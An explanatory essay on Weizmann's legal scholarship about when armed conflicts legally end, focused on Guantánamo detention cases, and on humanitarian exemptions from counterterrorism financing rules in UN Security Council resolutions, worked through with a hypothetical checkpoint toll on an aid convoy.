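In 2015 Mukhtar al-Warafi, a Yemeni prisoner at Guantánamo Bay, asked a federal court to release him, arguing that the war in Afghanistan was over. President Obama had told Congress in January that the American combat mission there had ended. The Justice Department replied that the fighting was continuing, so the government could keep holding him. Weizmann wrote her May 2015 post about this dispute while she was at Columbia.

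The government relied on a 2001 act of Congress that authorised force against those responsible for the September 11 attacks and anyone who had harboured them. The act has no end date. In *Hamdi v. Rumsfeld* (2004), the main Supreme Court opinion found that it allowed the government to detain enemy fighters, but applied the law-of-war rule that detention may last no longer than active hostilities. Al-Warafi's case therefore depended on what "active hostilities" are and who decides that they have stopped.

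### Three different endings

A government can end a combat mission by announcing that it is over, because the term "combat mission" only describes what the government has told its troops to do. Active hostilities end when the shooting stops. An armed conflict between states can last longer, until the armies have also stopped manoeuvring against each other, which the Fourth Geneva Convention calls the "general close of military operations".

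On Weizmann's account, states must start sending prisoners of war home once active hostilities end, even if the armed conflict continues. If two states agree a ceasefire in March and it holds, but both keep moving tanks along the border until September, the conflict lasts until September but repatriation must start in March. The Third Geneva Convention requires release "without delay after the cessation of active hostilities", though Weizmann notes an exception for prisoners who are facing prosecution or serving a sentence. A state may hold captured soldiers only to stop them from rejoining the fight, so it has no reason to keep them once the fight is over. IHL continues to protect prisoners until they get home.

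States adopted this rule in 1949 because earlier treaties required them to return prisoners only after the conclusion of peace, and after both world wars the peace treaties came long after the fighting ended. *USA, Guantánamo, End of “Active Hostilities” in Afghanistan?*, by Black and Wenk, reprints a 2016 ruling that gives this history.

Marty Lederman, a law professor who had worked at the Justice Department, read the government's brief as going further and claiming that it could keep holding al-Warafi even if the armed conflict had legally ended, as long as some lower-level fighting went on. Weizmann answered that the hostilities the Convention refers to are those within an armed conflict. Fighting between states cannot continue after the conflict ends, because any fighting between them is an armed conflict. She added that IHL never allows a state to hold someone without charge once the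 conflict is over.

Her argument is strongest for wars between states, but by 2015 the United States was helping the Afghan government fight the Taliban in a non-international armed conflict. She acknowledges that the official commentary on the rules for such conflicts seems to treat the end of active hostilities and the end of military operations as the same moment. She suggests that this is because a non-international conflict needs a certain intensity of fighting to exist. If so, her gap between March and September mostly disappears. Scattered shooting could continue after the conflict had legally ended, which makes the claim that Lederman described at least coherent. That claim still wouldn't help the government much, because without a conflict the government would need another legal basis for holding him.

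Weizmann also argues that the facts determine when hostilities end, whatever date a law or decree gives. Relying on facts is meant to stop conflicting political statements from weakening the protection that IHL gives. Under this test, a president can't keep prisoners by insisting that a finished war continues, and al-Warafi couldn't win his case by quoting Obama's speeches. Weizmann doesn't say whether active hostilities in Afghanistan had ended.

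### Who decides that a war is over

Klein (2016), in *When Does the War on Terror End?*, defends the opposite view, that the political branches decide when a war ends. After the American Civil War, people went to court over whether they had missed deadlines that depended on when the rebellion ended. The Supreme Court refused to work out when the fighting had stopped and used the dates in presidential proclamations. Klein thinks this was sensible, because judges aren't military experts and don't receive constant battlefield intelligence. He would still let a court hold the government to a public act that ended a war, even if the government's lawyers later denied that the act had ended it.

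Judge Royce Lamberth ruled against al-Warafi in July 2015. He also suggested the old Civil War cases might no longer be good law where they conflicted with newer decisions on Guantánamo. The plurality in *Hamdi* had asked whether "the record" showed that American troops were still in active combat, and Lamberth took this to mean that a court could look at the evidence. Klein thinks Lamberth read far too much into the words "the record."

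Judge Gladys Kessler followed Lamberth the next year in the case of Haji Hamdullah, an Afghan whom Afghan forces had captured in 2003. She gave the president's position some deference but did not treat it as decisive. She agreed that active hostilities can end before the close of military operations, the distinction Weizmann had drawn. But she held that they can also continue after combat operations end, and she found that they had. The United States still had nearly 10,000 troops in Afghanistan, and in 2015 its aircraft had released at least one weapon on more than 360 close air support missions.

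In 2017 another judge rejected a similar petition from Moath al-Alwi, whom the United States had held at Guantánamo since January 2002. Al-Alwi had also argued that his detention had lasted so long that it no longer fitted the traditional law of war, even if the conflict continued. The Supreme Court later refused to hear his appeal.

Kessler's approach to the law is close to Weizmann's, but it led to the same result as Klein's would have, because hundreds of air missions in a year counted against the prisoners under either approach. The two would lead to different results in a war with less fighting, and American troops left Afghanistan in August 2021. Klein had already argued in 2016 that terrorism by al-Qaeda affiliates elsewhere could reasonably persuade a court that the conflict was continuing. That is a weak limit on detention, because a network with no army or capital may never clearly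 stop fighting, and a prisoner could be held for life.

In a white paper for the Columbia Law School Human Rights Institute, Weizmann added another possible ending, when a state stops taking part in a conflict that others continue. She also examined which law governs detention and targeting once the law of armed conflict no longer applies. She later wrote a longer law review article on the end of armed conflict.

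The Institute's project on harmonising standards would have given prisoners like al-Warafi a stronger legal basis for seeking release. A state that adopted the full Geneva regime would have a direct duty to release captured fighters. Courts would not have to borrow that rule from the law of wars between states, but they would still have to decide whether the fighting had stopped.

### A toll at a checkpoint

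At the UN, Weizmann worked on how aid agencies can help people in territory held by groups that governments have listed as terrorist. Suppose the families across the road from the depot flee to a town controlled by a group on the UN's al-Qaeda sanctions list. A relief agency sends ten lorries of flour, and at the last checkpoint the group's men demand $50 a lorry.

IHL allows an impartial humanitarian organisation to offer its services to any party to a conflict, including this group. Weizmann explained the law in a 2019 Just Security post, written in a personal capacity. Aid doesn't legally count as interference in the conflict or as support for a party, though governments may worry that it helps or legitimises their enemy. She notes that aid work sometimes involves incidental payments such as tolls, taxes and permit fees.

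Counterterrorism law may treat the same $500 checkpoint fee as a crime. Resolution 2462, which the UN Security Council adopted on 28 March 2019, requires every state to make it a serious offence to provide funds, directly or indirectly, for the benefit of terrorist organisations "for any purpose", even if the money has no link to an attack. The agency doesn't want to help the group, but it knows who runs the checkpoint, and under the resolution that knowledge is enough. Weizmann warned that prosecutors could bring charges over such fees.

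The agency faces other risks besides the payment. Since 2001, many states have had broad bans on giving services or other support to terrorists, and these could cover first-aid training or visits to detainees. Weizmann cites a 2018 survey of 16 countries, in at least 10 of which practice suggested that the authorities treated healthcare as support for terrorism. Iraq charged doctors who had worked in hospitals under Islamic State. She also mentions an American doctor convicted of supporting al-Qaeda. His case is a weaker example because he had volunteered as a medic within its military structure, not as an impartial relief worker, although IHL still protects medical care for wounded fighters.

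Even if no prosecutor looks into the toll, the agency may not get as far as the checkpoint. Its bank may delay the transfer or close the account, because one small charity isn't worth the risk of a large fine. Donors may make the agency certify that it won't support listed groups, so it must either lose the grant or sign a promise that paying the toll might break. Some donors also want to screen the people who receive the aid. An article that Weizmann cites calls this screening a red line, since an impartial agency is supposed to feed people according to need. She also cites a report that aid workers in Nigeria questioned a counterterrorism clause from USAID, the US aid agency that closed in 2025. The easiest course for the agency is to send the flour to a town the government controls, where fewer people may need it.

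Governments have reason to care about the toll, because the money could buy a lot of rifles. If the convoy goes every week, the group collects $26,000 a year from one agency and would collect $260,000 from ten. But a criminal ban leaves the agency no lawful way to reach the town, and the group may have other people to tax.

### What the 2019 resolutions require

Resolution 2462 contains three safeguards. The Council "decides" that states must create the new offences consistently with IHL, human rights law and refugee law. It "demands" that all counterterrorism measures comply with the same bodies of law. It also "urges" states to take into account how measures against terrorist financing may affect "exclusively humanitarian activities", including medical care, by impartial organisations. The Council included similar safeguards in Resolution 2482, on terrorism and organised crime, which it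 adopted that July.

In *Respecting international humanitarian law and safeguarding humanitarian action in counterterrorism measures*, Weizmann argues that these two resolutions state the need to protect aid more explicitly than ever before. She reads them as a basis for states to exclude impartial humanitarian and medical work from their counterterrorism measures altogether. The article appeared in the *International Review of the Red Cross* with a note that the views were her own. That year she also published two book chapters on related questions, one with Emanuela-Chiara Gillard.

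The sentence in resolution 2462 that obliges states to criminalise terrorist financing also requires them to do so consistently with IHL, so the duty does not conflict with the Geneva Conventions. This largely answers the objection that the duty overrides the Conventions because UN Charter obligations prevail over other treaties. Weizmann also cites a 1971 opinion of the International Court of Justice, under which whether a Council text is binding depends on its wording, the discussions that led to it, the Charter provisions it invokes and the circumstances. A paragraph may therefore bind states even without the word "decides".

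Some states had already written safeguards of their own, and they would treat the agency's toll quite differently:

- In Somalia, the Council's own exemption from financial sanctions covered payments needed to deliver urgent aid on time. It would probably cover a toll, but the Council had to keep renewing it.
- The European Union's 2017 directive puts the work of impartial humanitarian organisations outside its scope, but only in the preamble.
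- New Zealand allows a "reasonable excuse" for giving property to a listed group. The law's example is food, clothing or medicine for someone's essential needs, and cash at a checkpoint is harder to fit into that.
- The Philippines protects humanitarian organisations that the state recognises, and its Anti-Terrorism Council decides which ones qualify.

The complete exclusion Weizmann asks for would be safer for the agency than any of these, except perhaps the Somali exemption. It would also be better than making the agency apply for permission each time. Her article cites research describing UN exemption requests as slow, complex and unpredictable.

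Other critics thought the resolutions were too weak. Human Rights Watch's *UN Security Council resolution undermines aid human rights work* (2019) pointed out that the Council only "urges" states to consider the effect on aid, sets no benchmarks and does not define terrorism. Scott Paul and Kathryn Achilles, who worked for Oxfam, praised Weizmann's post in Just Security's *Correcting Course*, but thought that few governments would turn such vague wording into real protection. They wanted the law to exempt specific payments from prosecution. Their model was an American bill from 2013, never passed, that would have protected payments necessary and incidental to genuine aid work if the organisation had only humanitarian aims and did its best to limit the benefit to the listed group.

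The $500 toll would probably have met that test. Weizmann had conceded in 2019 that the resolution was less explicit than some earlier safeguards, so she and the Oxfam writers disagreed mainly about how much its wording would achieve, and the Oxfam writers were probably right about that. Her reading is most useful to a government that already wants to exempt aid but worries that the Council forbids it, and does little for an agency whose government prefers to leave the law vague.

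### The exemption and its limits

The Council became more specific in December 2021, when it adopted resolution 2615 on aid under its Afghanistan sanctions. *Counterterrorism sanctions and war* calls this an important step. On 9 December 2022, resolution 2664 created an exemption from the asset freezes in all UN sanctions regimes. Under it, providing funds, goods or services is not a violation if it is necessary for the timely delivery of humanitarian assistance or supports other activities that meet basic human needs. The ICRC said this would help reconcile UN sanctions with IHL.

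The exemption covers only UN bodies, international organisations, humanitarian organisations with observer status at the General Assembly, and NGOs that receive government funding and take part in UN response plans or in aid groups coordinated by OCHA (Lewis, Kapoor and Modirzadeh, *Resolution 2664 (2022) and Counterterrorism Measures*, 2024). It extends to their employees and implementing partners. If the agency with the flour belongs to one of these groups, paying the toll no longer breaches the UN asset freeze. The exemption does not cover a village charity that does the same work alone, with money from relatives abroad.

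The Council at first limited the exemption to two years for the sanctions on Islamic State and al-Qaeda, which matter most in this example. China, France, India, Kenya and Russia had raised concerns, and India abstained. Near the end of the two years, a UN special rapporteur said in Scoop's *Special Rapporteur Urges Security Council To Renew Humanitarian Exemption To Counter-Terrorism Sanctions* that agencies found it easier to make payments, donors were more willing to give and banks were less likely to refuse transfers. The rapporteur also said there was no evidence that more aid was reaching terrorist groups. Much of the reporting came from people who wanted the exemption to continue, but The Global Observatory's *An Indefinite Humanitarian Carve-out for the ISIL/al-Qaida UN Sanctions Regime* (2024) adds that UN sanctions experts had seen no such evidence either.

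Resolution 2761, which the Council passed unanimously on 6 December 2024, made the exemption indefinite for this regime as well, so it continues unless the Council votes to change it. Russia had apparently wanted another two-year limit. The new wording is slightly stricter. Agencies must now make reasonable efforts to "eliminate or in any event minimize" any benefit to listed groups, where the 2022 wording was only "minimize". The agency should therefore try to negotiate the toll away and keep a record of the attempt.

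OCHA and other bodies called for the extension. There is no evidence that Weizmann helped draft either resolution or that her article influenced the Council.

Both resolutions apply only to UN asset freezes, not to national or EU sanctions, although the United States, Britain and the EU have added similar exemptions to some of their own. Lewis and colleagues also consider it unsettled whether the exemption covers the crimes of financing and supporting terrorism that the Council requires states to include in their laws. The agency's $500 may therefore be lawful under the UN's al-Qaeda sanctions but still be a crime under a national law that implements resolution 2462. A state can remove that risk by writing the exemption into its own criminal law, as Weizmann recommended in 2021.
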